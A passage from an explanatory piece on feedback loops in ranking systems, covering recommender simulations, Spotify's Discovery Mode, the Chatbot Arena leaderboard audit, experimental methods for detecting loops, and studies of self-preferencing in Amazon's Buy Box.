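Chaney and colleagues then simulated what happens when a system keeps learning from such clicks. Their 100 artificial users had fixed tastes and chose one item per round, guided by their own preferences and by the order of the list. Ten new items arrived each round. The researchers tested four common methods:

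- ranking items by popularity
- matching an item's attributes to a user's past choices
- following the choices of a user's friends
- looking for patterns across all users' choices, known as matrix factorisation

They compared these methods with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on each user's true tastes. To measure how alike two users had become, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. Two people who have each watched ten films, with five in common, score 5/15, or 33%.

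Users with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers looked for overlap above the ideal level. When they trained the system only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. When they retrained it every round, overlap rose above the ideal under all four methods and kept rising, with no matching gain in users' enjoyment of their choices. The users who enjoyed their items least had generally become most like their nearest neighbour.

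The retrained system also started with only ten rounds of data from before any recommendations, while the system trained once had 50. Some of the extra overlap may therefore come from having less initial data.

For sellers, the more important result is that matrix factorisation concentrated users' choices on fewer items than attribute matching did, even though both methods made users alike to a similar degree. One method can therefore push out more producers than another without making users any more alike.

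### When tastes follow the recommendations

Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed, so the system's mistakes drove the loop. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a loop that can occur even if the system makes no mistakes, because the recommendations change what the user likes. In the simplest version of their model, a user's interest in an item changes each time the system shows it:

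next interest = c × current interest + a constant

This has the same form as the earlier formula for the gap between two sellers, with c as the loop strength. If c is above 1, interest generally keeps moving further from where it began. The paper also proves a version that includes chance events. Interest eventually reaches extreme values if it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and of falling when it is below. It goes to an extreme and stays there if each step is limited in size and the average push away from the middle does not shrink to zero.

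In the simulations, each click raised a user's interest by a small amount, and each ignored recommendation lowered it by the same amount. An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%. If each click adds 0.01, an average user takes about 160 showings to move from 73% to 88%. A user who starts at −1, with a 27% chance of clicking, drifts down to 12% just as quickly. Someone who starts at 0 can go either way, depending on the first few clicks.

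Jiang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing five items to show in each of 5,000 rounds. Users' interests became extreme fastest when the system was given information about which ones would grow most quickly, and next fastest when it was given the user's exact current interests. Two standard methods that try out uncertain items were slower, and random choice was slowest. Better predictions made this loop worse because an accurate system reliably picks what the user will click. Interests still drifted under random recommendations because seeing each item changed them.

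This depends on whether people really respond that way. Someone who has just bought a kettle, for example, is usually less interested in buying another. Jiang and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from real services: the films that one recommendation site suggested to its users became less varied over time, but on Facebook, people's own choices did more than the algorithm to narrow what they saw.

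In both simulations, the platform controls what it shows and how it retrains. The researchers made assumptions about how users respond, so the results show how a feedback loop can arise, but they don't measure how strong the loop is on any real service.

### Paying for recommendations on Spotify

A platform can also deliberately boost chosen items. On the music service Spotify, artists and labels can mark songs as priorities through Discovery Mode. Spotify's *Discovery Mode* page says the recommendation algorithms use the mark as an extra signal, which makes a song more likely to appear but does not guarantee it. The boost applies only in Radio, Autoplay and several kinds of personalised mix, according to Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts*.

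Artists pay nothing in advance. Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from a selected song's streams in those places and takes no commission on its streams elsewhere. A song that would have had 10,000 streams in those places without being selected needs about 14,300 to earn the same amount, or 43% more. It can need fewer if new listeners also play it in other parts of Spotify.

As with sellers joining FBA, no artist gains an edge if they all join, but each still loses 30% of the royalties from those streams. Spotify (2021) rejected the idea of such a race to the bottom in a letter to two members of the US Congress, saying that small artists benefited most and that algorithmic discovery produced only a small percentage of all streams.

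Artists currently need at least 25,000 monthly listeners to qualify, and each song needs 20 streams in the past 28 days in the places where the boost applies. Spotify says the tool works best with an audience of at least that size, but the rule means artists need some exposure before they can buy more. That fits poorly with the letter's claim that even the smallest artists could use the same tool as the biggest labels.

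### Does the boost outlast the campaign?

Spotify has said that listeners' reactions to a song during a campaign can affect later recommendations. In its announcement of the first test, *Amplifying Artist Input in Your Personalized Recommendations*, it said it would keep trying a song in similar sessions if listeners liked it and quickly pull it back if they didn't. The current Discovery Mode page also says that Spotify considers poor engagement when deciding what to recommend in future. In the 2021 letter, Spotify added that songs could still be recommended after artists switched the tool off.

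This may help a song for longer than it deserves, depending on whether Spotify's algorithm counts totals that grow with exposure, such as saves and plays, or rates, such as the share of listeners who skip the song. Spotify has not said how much weight it gives to each.

The letter reported that the pilot had increased artists' listeners by more than 40% on average. It described no control group, so some of that growth may have come from tours, new releases or a good choice of songs. Results also varied a lot. One artist entered 33 songs; 14 did very well and the rest had neutral or negative results.

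Spotify now gives artists two estimates of the extra streams from Discovery Mode, which it explains in *Understanding your Discovery Mode performance report*. One compares a song's current streams with those in the 28 days before the artist first selected it. If the song has been in the programme for a year, this method counts all its growth over that year as an effect of the boost. The other uses a machine-learning model to predict how many streams the song would have had without Discovery Mode. This is a better comparison, but it depends on the model being right.

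Neither figure shows a lasting effect. Spotify also counts how many people save a song or add it to a playlist within 14 days of hearing it, and stops updating those figures 14 days after the campaign. Saves may lead to more plays later, but the reports don't show whether the algorithm keeps recommending the song more often after the campaign than it otherwise would. Many campaigns may not have a clear end, because they renew every month by default, according to Spotify's *Choosing your Discovery Mode campaign duration*. As long as an artist stays in the programme, the boost works like Amazon's permanent adjustments.

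Spotify controls the size of the boost, where it applies and which listener reactions count afterwards. It has published estimates of how the boost affects listening, but not of how that listening affects later recommendations.

The lawsuit over Discovery Mode has not filled this gap. Genevieve Capolongo, a Spotify subscriber, sued the company in November 2025, calling the programme "modern payola", after the old practice of paying for radio play. She alleged that Spotify presented playlists as personal while hiding the commercial arrangements behind them. On 30 April 2026, a federal judge in New York sent the dispute to private arbitration, dismissed the claims made on behalf of other users and put the case on hold, as Music Business Worldwide reports in *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit*. The judge enforced Spotify's terms of use without deciding whether Discovery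 Mode is lawful, according to The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design*. In June, the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow was signing up users with similar complaints on its page *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026), but it has since stopped taking new clients.

TikTok has used a more direct method than Spotify, where artists choose the songs to promote and accept a lower royalty for a better chance of exposure. Forbes reported in January 2023 that TikTok's staff could pick individual videos and push them into users' feeds until they reached a target number of views, which employees called "heating". According to internal documents that Forbes cited, heated videos made up 1% to 2% of daily views. A heated video may win its creator followers who keep watching after the push ends. But the share of views measures only the size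 of the push, so to show a lasting effect, TikTok would have to compare the later reach of heated videos with that of similar videos it had left alone.

### A leaderboard that produces training data

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now just Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that works out each competitor's strength from the results of paired contests. In its basic form:

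chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Arena reports these strengths as points. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads by 100 points should win 64% of votes, and one that leads by 10 points should win just over 51%.

On Arena, a feedback loop can run through the companies that build the models. When a model takes part in a contest, or "battle", its developer can receive the user's request and use it to train a later model. If that model scores higher and Arena shows it more often, the developer gets more data to train the next one. A high rank doesn't directly attract more votes the way a place on a bestseller list attracts buyers, because voters can't see the models' names.

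*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this arrangement using records of two million battles. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. Arena disputes many of the paper's conclusions, although the two sides agree on more of the facts than their language suggests.

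### Testing many versions and publishing one

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under false names and publishes scores only for models that become public. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, and ten from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the separate image leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories.

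A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score can benefit from luck. To show this, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can choose between the two scores benefits from the noise by keeping the higher one. The table uses the margins in this test, about 21 points, to estimate how far the best score would exceed the true one, on average, if every version were equally good.

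| Versions tested | With the margins in this test | With four times as many votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 12 points |

Arena's own estimate is close to this, at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested a much larger gain, but they give it as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The objection is fair, and the test with identical copies is better evidence.

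Private versions usually differ in quality too, and Arena argues that helping companies find the best one is useful. The Decoder quotes Arena's team as calling it a "positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. But customers may not get the version that voters like best. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its high-scoring Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

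The lucky part of a score fades as new votes arrive after the release, so private testing on its own gives a temporary boost. But every private version also collects users' requests, and that data could have a longer effect. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

### Who received the data?

Arena also decides how often each model appears. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles. The highest figure was 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small company. These are single-day peaks, so the usual differences were smaller.

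Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share of the data from the number of battles its models had fought.

| Group | Estimated share of data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All companies with closed models, including these two | 61.4% |
| 83 models that anyone can download but that are not fully open source | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Arena said the low figure for open models was wrong and gave its own as 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about what counts as open. Arena counts every downloadable model as open, and adding the last two rows of the table gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

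A company that runs its own model receives every request Arena sends to it. If an outside firm runs the model, the developer often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the conversations. Counting battles therefore understates large companies' advantage in access to data. But both companies receive the same request when their models face each other in a battle, so one company can gain data without taking it from another.

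Arena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. This is reasonable because people who come to the site for help want good answers, but it means that Arena distributes training data partly according to past success, so a high score could lead to more data.

Removing models has the opposite effect. The researchers found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of closed models and 88% to 89% of the others. A retired model keeps its old results while users' requests change. Russian requests, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model was good at Russian but was retired early, its score would never have reflected this, just as the recommender system never detected that people liked science fiction.

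### What was the data worth?

To estimate the value of Arena's data, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data. They then used another AI model to judge the copies' answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, on 500 difficult requests from a test called ArenaHard.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
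|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but its general knowledge did not improve. The training seems to have made the model better at the kind of requests Arena receives. Also, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the result does not show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's, but a match across existing models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters.

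The comparison also provides little evidence about the advantage of having more data than a rival. It compares a model with no Arena data to models with plenty, but in practice even small companies can use the data that Arena publishes. Most of the gain came from the first 30%. If the benefit keeps levelling off, a company that already has a lot of data will gain little from another month's data.

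The strength of the whole loop depends on every link in it. If a ten-point lead brought a company 5% more battles, and 5% more data added two points to its next model's score, the loop strength would be 0.2 from one model to the next, and the loop would add only a quarter to any lasting advantage. Arena controls how much data it passes on and how strongly scores affect battles, but it hasn't published the size of that effect on battles. Singh and colleagues measured who received the data and tested its value on a substitute for the leaderboard. Their results aren't enough to calculate the real loop strength.

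### What has Arena changed?

Arena promised several reforms in its reply and has carried out some of them. The table compares the audit with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, and the updates in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private versions | Up to 27 from one company on the main leaderboard | Still several per company, if Arena has capacity |
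| Scores of privately tested models | No special label | Labelled "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release |
| Unequal numbers of battles | Peak daily rates from 3.3% to 34% | Arena gives less weight to types of battle that occur often |
| Retired models | Official list covered 47 | Public list of all models retired from battles |
| Data from private tests | Went to the companies | Still goes to the companies |

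Arena's "preliminary" label, introduced in September 2025, warns readers that a score may be inflated by luck until new votes correct it. Companies can still withdraw a private version without disclosing its score. The new weights, introduced in July 2025, make the scores fairer to models that appear less often, but they don't affect how much data each company receives, so the possible feedback loop through training remains.

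Arena may also have changed how it chooses models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) said that public models typically had an equal chance of appearing, with exceptions such as showing new and leading models more often. The current policy omits that example and mentions only adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and users' experience, but this wording still allows Arena to favour leading models.

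Arena's changelog for May 2026 contains direct evidence that earlier exposure can affect votes. Two months before, Arena had begun turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen ones. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the same chat. Perhaps a related model's style fitted better with the earlier answers, or users had grown used to that style. Either way, companies whose models people already used had an advantage that did not come from the new answer alone.

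Arena corrected for both effects by adding them to the formula for the scores. In simplified form, the result of a vote now depends on:

A's score − B's score + effect of position + effect of the earlier company

The formula estimates the last two terms from the votes, so they no longer count towards either model's score. Arena did not say how large the effects were.

Another change lets past votes influence the scores of new models. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it launched AutoEval on 30 July 2026 to score new models before enough people have voted on them. Arena trained an AI model on millions of past votes to predict which answer people would prefer, and now uses its predictions as the first votes on new models. In tests on models released after the training data ended, the AI's rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with those from human voters. When the true gap between two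 models was over ten points, it picked the better one more than 90% of the time.

Those are good results, and Arena replaces the automatic scores once enough people have voted. But Arena also suggests using these scores to pick the most promising models from a large pool before paying for a full test with human voters, and this use is risky. If the AI undervalues an unusual model because past voters never saw anything like it, that model may not reach the human voters who could show the AI was wrong.

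## How can a platform test its own ranking for a loop?

Amazon, Spotify and Arena could each measure what outside researchers had to guess, because they hold the scores and can change them on purpose. Comparing old scores with new ones isn't enough, because lasting differences between sellers could produce a high correlation without any loop. For example, if sellers' scores run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.3, and this week's score predicts next week's with a typical error of 0.1, the correlation between the two weeks is 0.94.

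Feedback is the difference between a seller's next score and the score the seller would have received if the platform had not used today's score. The platform never observes that alternative score, so it has to run an experiment. The most direct experiment would be to switch the ranking off occasionally. But Wager and colleagues point out that other software often depends on the scores, and it may be unclear what that software should do without them.

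### Adding noise to the scores

Their alternative is to disturb the scores slightly:

1. Compute every seller's score as usual.
2. Draw a small random number for each seller, add it to the score that the ranking uses, and keep a record of it.
3. Wait one period and compute the next scores from the new data.
4. Check whether sellers who drew higher numbers now have higher scores.

The noise was assigned to sellers at random, so it can be related to their next scores only if the ranking affected those scores. The platform must keep the noise out of the sellers' permanent records, or it will carry over into the next scores and look like a loop.

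If the response is a straight line, the estimate is:

loop strength = covariance of the next scores with the noise ÷ variance of the noise

A platform can measure the loop by tossing a coin for each seller to decide whether to raise or lower their published score by 0.01. Suppose the raised sellers average 0.802 a week later and the lowered ones average 0.798. A difference of 0.02 in the published scores has produced a difference of 0.004 in the scores a week later, so the loop strength is 0.004 / 0.02 = 0.2.

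The uncertainty of the estimate is:

standard error = residual deviation ÷ (noise deviation × √number of sellers)

The residual deviation is the typical error in predicting a seller's next score from the current one. With a residual deviation of 0.1, a noise deviation of 0.01 and a million sellers, the standard error is 0.1 ÷ (0.01 × 1,000) = 0.01. If the platform ignored the current scores, it would have to use 0.3 instead of 0.1 and would need nine million sellers for the same precision.

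A standard error of 0.01 gives a margin of about 0.02 either way, which is precise enough for a weak loop but not for a strong one, because a loop strength between 0.88 and 0.92 multiplies a lasting advantage by between 8 and 12.5. With only 1,000 sellers, the standard error would be 0.32, which is too large to be useful. The platform could reduce it to 0.03 by using ten times as much noise, but this might often give the default place to the wrong seller.

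### When the response is not a straight line

Loop strength can vary along the scale, so Wager and colleagues estimate a curve showing how much each published score boosts the next one. They first fit a smooth curve that predicts the next score from the current score before noise, which accounts for trends and for the tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards the average. They then use the noise to explain the remaining variation. For example, comparing sellers who scored 0.80 before noise but had published scores of 0.79 or 0.81 shows how much a small change matters at that level. Combining these comparisons along the whole scale produces the boost curve, and its slope at any point is the loop strength there.

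The method can't find the height of the curve, because noise shows only the effect of differences between scores. It also assumes that feedback simply adds to the score an item would have had without it. Sudden jumps, such as those at an eligibility limit, are easier to estimate if the analyst knows where to look.

Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier (a program that sorts items into types) in a working search engine. The engineers were about to connect the classifier to other prediction systems and worried that this would create loops. The pilot tested the method on artificial feedback rather than a live loop. The researchers fitted the classifier to half of about 100,000 records from old logs and added feedback to the other half over five simulated periods. Their feedback rules broke the assumption that effects add up, but the method still recovered roughly the right curve.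 It was also accurate in six further simulations, including one with no feedback.

### Why marketplaces are harder to test

Search results and sellers compete for places, but the basic noise method treats each item separately. In the kettle example with a bonus for last week's ratings, if Ana gets one extra point, she gains two buyers and Ben loses two, so her next score rises by 0.1 points and his falls by 0.1. Comparing each seller's next score with that seller's own noise gives an estimate of 0.1, although the loop strength for the gap between them is 0.2. The platform can correct this by comparing the difference between the rivals' next scores with the difference between their noise.

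Long scoring periods can also hide a loop. Suppose a score covers 52 weeks, and each point of extra exposure this week adds 0.01 points to the score in each of the next 52 weeks. Those additions total 0.52 points, enough to double a lasting advantage. A one-week test with a standard error of 0.01 would find only the first 0.01, which it couldn't distinguish from zero. The platform could instead draw each seller's noise once and keep it for months, so that the effect has time to build up.

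Testing a new rule on only some sellers can also exaggerate its effect, as with the boost that moved 20 sales from Ben to Ana. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a platform that boosts half of its new advertisements, which then overtake the other half. The boost would not put one half ahead of the other if the platform applied it to all new advertisements.

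Facebook, TikTok and other platforms use a design called counterfactual interleaving to deal with this. The platform ranks all sellers twice, once under the old rule and once under the new one. It puts a random group of treated sellers in their positions from the new ranking and a control group in their positions from the old one, then fills the gaps with everyone else. Each treated seller therefore appears roughly where it would if the new rule applied to all sellers.

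Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this design gives the right answer on average if past results don't affect the ranking. It can fail badly if they do. The researchers used the design at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, with 10% of advertisements in each group. Tencent's system lowered an advertisement's score when earlier predictions had been too high and raised it when they had been too low. The new rule made these corrections smaller.

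Simulations consistently favoured the new rule, but the live test suggested that it cut advertising spending by 23%, views by 27% and the value of sales by 21%. If the new rule was no worse than the old one, the test was wrong by more than 20 percentage points on all three measures. The true effect is unknown, so these figures don't measure the test's bias.

Zhu and colleagues blame the corrections. Treated advertisements kept higher scores at first, so the system built up more evidence that it had overrated them and lowered their scores later in the day. That loop is self-correcting, whereas a reinforcing loop should usually bias the test the other way, because treated sellers would collect extra ratings and then compete with rivals who lacked them.

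They also suggest a simple check: score both groups under the same rule. Since assignment was random, the averages should match. At Tencent, the correction factors were nearly identical in the morning, but the treated group's had clearly fallen by the end of the day. Such a drift is direct evidence that earlier exposure has changed later scores.

### When both test groups feed the same record

Platforms more often divide their users than their sellers, but this can hide a loop completely. Suppose Amazon applied the FBA exemption for only half its shoppers. The exemption is worth ten points to Ana, and the loop strength is 0.5. Her lead would settle at 20 points if the exemption applied for everyone, and at zero if it applied for no one. But orders from both halves go into the same seller record, so the loop raises her lead in both. In the test, her lead settles at 15 points in the half with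 the exemption and 5 in the other. Amazon would see a difference of ten points, which is the fixed advantage alone, and conclude that there was no loop.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this kind of error symbiosis bias. They found signs of it in a large recommender system that tested showing users more new content. The change applied to a quarter of the test, with each country assigned as a whole. Users in the untreated countries also watched more new content, especially if their tastes overlapped with those in treated countries, probably because data from both groups trained the same system. The evidence is a correlation between countries, so other differences between them may have contributed.

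The researchers compared three ways of keeping the groups apart:

| What the platform separates | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Each algorithm learns only from its own users | Less data for both algorithms |
| Clusters of users | Whole groups, such as countries, get the same algorithm | Less precise results |
| Users and items | Each group of users sees only its own share of the items | Less data and a smaller catalogue |

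In simulations, all three separation methods reduced the error. In the main comparison, splitting both users and items worked best and clusters worked least well, but clusters left the algorithms enough data to avoid creating a new error. Without any separation, the worst tests overstated how often users accepted recommendations by nearly ten times.

Amazon could keep two sets of ratings for Ana, one from each group of shoppers. But she has only one business, and could use the profit from one group to cut prices for both. Amazon would have to divide sellers into groups as well to measure that part of the loop.

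Sharing data can even make the worse algorithm win. The recommender that gave up on science fiction after ten unlucky trials would do badly on its own. In a test with shared data, it could learn from a rival that kept trying science fiction, while the failed suggestions counted against the rival. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that sharing data can reverse the test's result for several simple algorithms. The test still ranks the algorithms correctly if the worse one's fault is trying too many options. They suggest checking whether overall results get worse as the platform moves more users to the apparent winner. If they do, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

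Small tests can miss effects that need a large audience. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a new thumbnail design at the games platform Roblox that made no significant difference in tests before either of its two launches. Results improved after both launches. Creators had adapted their images to the design, and the content it favoured may have gained exposure that led to further exposure. The paper gives no figures, and other changes after the launches could have contributed to the improvement. It recommends a test stage in which half the users get the new version, to see whether the effect grows with the share of users.

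A newer method shares only some of the data between the models being compared. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a system that bids for advertising space. Each model trains on the other's data only when it would have ranked the same advertisement nearly as high and bid nearly as much. In a live trial, versions of this filter kept measures such as the cost per click closer to those of a model trained without interference than sharing all the data or none of it did. The best settings varied, so a platform would have to find its own.

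### Holding users back and taking a boost away

A holdout group is a set of users or items that a platform keeps away from a change, often for months. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Netflix, in an experiment with almost 8.6 million subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, but the least popular titles hardly gained.

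So a recommender that learns from its own results does not necessarily concentrate attention further with each update. But the control group still received recommendations from the older system, so the test measured only the effect of two months of improvements. To measure the full effect of recommendations, Netflix would need a group that saw titles in random order. Those subscribers would lose a lot, since about 80% of viewing comes from recommendations.

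A marketplace could instead choose the default seller at random on, say, 1% of page visits, so that earlier scores would not influence those orders. However, a product that sells 200 units a week would get only about two such orders a week.

A platform can boost something briefly and keep measuring after the boost ends to see whether the effect lasts. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied such a case on a Chinese short-video app that was trying to get users to go to bed. For about a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised the scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers it was late. It did this for a random 10% of users, who each saw at most one boosted video.

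The treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app during those hours. Over the next eight weeks, their night-time use stayed roughly 4% to 7% higher, and the app continued to recommend more games, anime and celebrity videos to them. Luo and colleagues conclude that the reminders revealed an interest in entertainment that the algorithm had underestimated. Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected.

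The persistence is well established, but its cause is less certain. Treated users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category. Better recommendations could explain this, but so could a new habit of staying up late. The effect is surprisingly large given that only 18% of the treated group received a reminder.

Dividing users works better here than in the Amazon example because the app keeps a separate profile of each user's interests. A platform should randomise whatever carries the effect from one period to the next, which is the user's profile on a video app and the seller's record in a marketplace.

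### Looking for influence in old ratings

Platforms have years of ratings from before anyone planned an experiment. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) try to identify which ratings in a single undated table were influenced by a recommender. They treat the observed ratings as the sum of users' true preferences and ratings caused by recommendations.

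Many combinations of the two could produce the same table, so the method needs strong assumptions. The recommender suggests items similar to those a user already rated, users accept suggestions at a constant rate, and each further round has less effect. The researchers then break the table into patterns, such as a tendency for people who like one war film to like others. Under their assumptions, the strengths of these patterns follow a formula:

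observed strength = true strength ÷ (1 − α × true strength²)

Here α is the rate at which users accept suggestions. If α is 1, a pattern with a true strength of 0.5 appears as 0.67, and one with a true strength of 0.8 appears as 2.2. Recommendations exaggerate strong patterns most, and the method reverses this exaggeration.

The formula resembles the one for the gap between two sellers, with α × true strength² as the loop strength. The method assumes that the loop strength is below 1, so it can't detect a loop that grows without limit. The researchers also set α to 1 for all real data instead of estimating it.

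Sinha and colleagues estimated that recommendations had affected 4% to 5% of ratings on Jester, a joke site without a recommender, compared with 27% on Netflix. On the film site MovieLens, the figure rose from 28% in the smallest dataset to 38% in the largest. They attribute the rise to years of accumulated recommendations, but the larger datasets also contain many more films.

Their test on data from Music Lab is harder to interpret because they seem to have misdescribed one of the two datasets. They found an influence of 11% in a dataset they describe as having no download counts and 15% in one that had them. But the datasets have 7,149 and 7,192 users, which add up to exactly the 14,341 people in the whole experiment. The datasets therefore seem to be the experiment's two versions, both of which showed counts to most visitors. If so, the higher figure reflects the ranking by downloads,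 not the presence of the counts.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that measurements from a single moment can't show the history behind them, because preferences and recommendations have already shaped each other. Old ratings may still help a platform decide where to experiment first.

### A test plan for a metric adjustment

To test whether striking out delivery complaints against FBA sellers starts a loop, Amazon could strike out those against merchant-fulfilled sellers too, in randomly chosen parts of the store. This would remove the difference in treatment there without lowering anyone's score.

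Amazon would first group sellers who often offer the same products, so that most competition happens within groups. It would then pick half of the groups for the extension. Large merchants who sell in every category don't fit into any group and would need a separate analysis. If results normally vary by about five points between groups, around 100 groups in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect.

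Every week, Amazon would record how often each seller held the Buy Box, how many orders and new ratings followed, and two versions of the seller's score. The first would be the ordinary score, which would rise as soon as complaints were removed from it, whether or not there was a loop. The second would use the same formula but count every complaint for every seller, so it should change only if the extra exposure affects later results. Amazon would also track prices, stock, switches to FBA and closures to see whether sellers were investing or giving up.

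The extension should last at least as long as the longest period the score covers. Amazon would then withdraw it and keep measuring for the same length of time. This would take four months with a 60-day metric and two years with the 12-month metric from the Italian case.

The table shows how much merchant-fulfilled sellers should gain on their FBA rivals in a six-month trial if the extension is worth two points. It lists the gain for different monthly loop strengths, using the score that counts every complaint.

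| | No loop | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one month | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| After six months | 0 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Three months after withdrawal | 0 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 12.0 |

Loop strengths of 0.9 and 1 are easiest to tell apart in the measurements taken after withdrawal, because by then the gain has begun to shrink at 0.9 but has not changed at 1.

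## How can outsiders tell favouritism from better service?

Researchers outside Amazon have to work from what they can see, because they can't add noise to its scores or extend a rule to half its sellers. On the website, favouritism and good service can look the same. If Ana's kettle arrives in two days and Ben's takes a week, Amazon may feature Ana because it favours FBA or because customers want their kettles sooner. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, acknowledged to Congress that the Buy Box favoured offers with Prime delivery, but said this was because customers want faster delivery.

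*Steering in One Click* (Raval, 2022) describes a case that delivery speed only partly explains. Amazon held the Buy Box for a Nintendo Switch game at $25.10. A merchant-fulfilled seller asked $24.97, but would have delivered at least six days later. An FBA seller asked $24.99 and promised the same delivery date as Amazon. Slow delivery is a good reason to pass over the merchant-fulfilled seller, but it doesn't explain why Amazon beat the FBA seller. The FBA seller may have had worse ratings, though, and would have saved the buyer only 11 cents.

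### Comparing offers that look alike

Outsiders can test for favouritism by comparing many offers that are alike in everything visible except who sells or ships them. Exact matches are rare, so Raval used a statistical model to adjust for the differences. It uses the price, whether the product is in stock, who sells and ships it, and the seller's ratings to predict which offer will win the Buy Box. The data covered about 834,000 products in the US, UK, Germany and France in December 2020 and January 2021.

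The model predicted the right result for 88% of products, or 80% of those with more than one offer. Raval's *Online Appendix for "Steering in One Click"* (2023) reports the same accuracy and shows that the model did worst when Amazon left the Buy Box empty, which it predicted only 36% of the time.

Raval then expressed Amazon's preferences as price differences. The table shows how much more Amazon's retail arm could charge than a "perfect" independent seller (one with a million ratings and 100% positive feedback) and still have the same chance of winning.

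| | Against a perfect FBA seller | Against a perfect merchant-fulfilled seller |
|---|---|---|
| All products | 16% | 46% |
| Only products with a Buy Box winner | 10% | 31% |
| Books | 61% | 164% |

The first row also implies a premium for FBA itself. Since 1.46 ÷ 1.16 is about 1.26, a perfect FBA seller could charge about 26% more than an equally perfect merchant-fulfilled seller. If Ana and Ben each had 1,000 ratings, 90% of them positive, the premium would be about 23%.

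The main weakness is that Raval had no data on delivery times. Some of the 26% must therefore reflect faster delivery, and the model can't show how much. If FBA offers usually arrive sooner, the FBA label will predict winners well even if Amazon cares only about speed, so the model's accuracy doesn't prove favouritism. Amazon's 16% advantage over FBA sellers is harder to explain by delivery speed, since Amazon ships both kinds of offer under the same Prime promise.

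Raval also simulated a Buy Box that treated perfect sellers of all three kinds equally. The share of Buy Boxes held by Amazon's retail arm fell by 7 percentage points, and the combined share of Amazon and FBA sellers fell by 11. The simulation kept prices and shipping methods fixed, although sellers would probably change both. In the 2022 text, removing only the preference for the retail arm over FBA sellers made little difference. Raval has since revised that conclusion, and a 2024 abstract of *Steering in One Click* describes the effects of both preferences as large.

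*Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, by Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, makes a similar comparison for search results, using a browser extension that recorded what shoppers saw. Amazon's own brands ranked above products that looked similar in the data, and their extra prominence was 30% to 60% as large as that of sponsored products. This result has the same weakness as Raval's, because shoppers may like Amazon's brands for reasons missing from the data.

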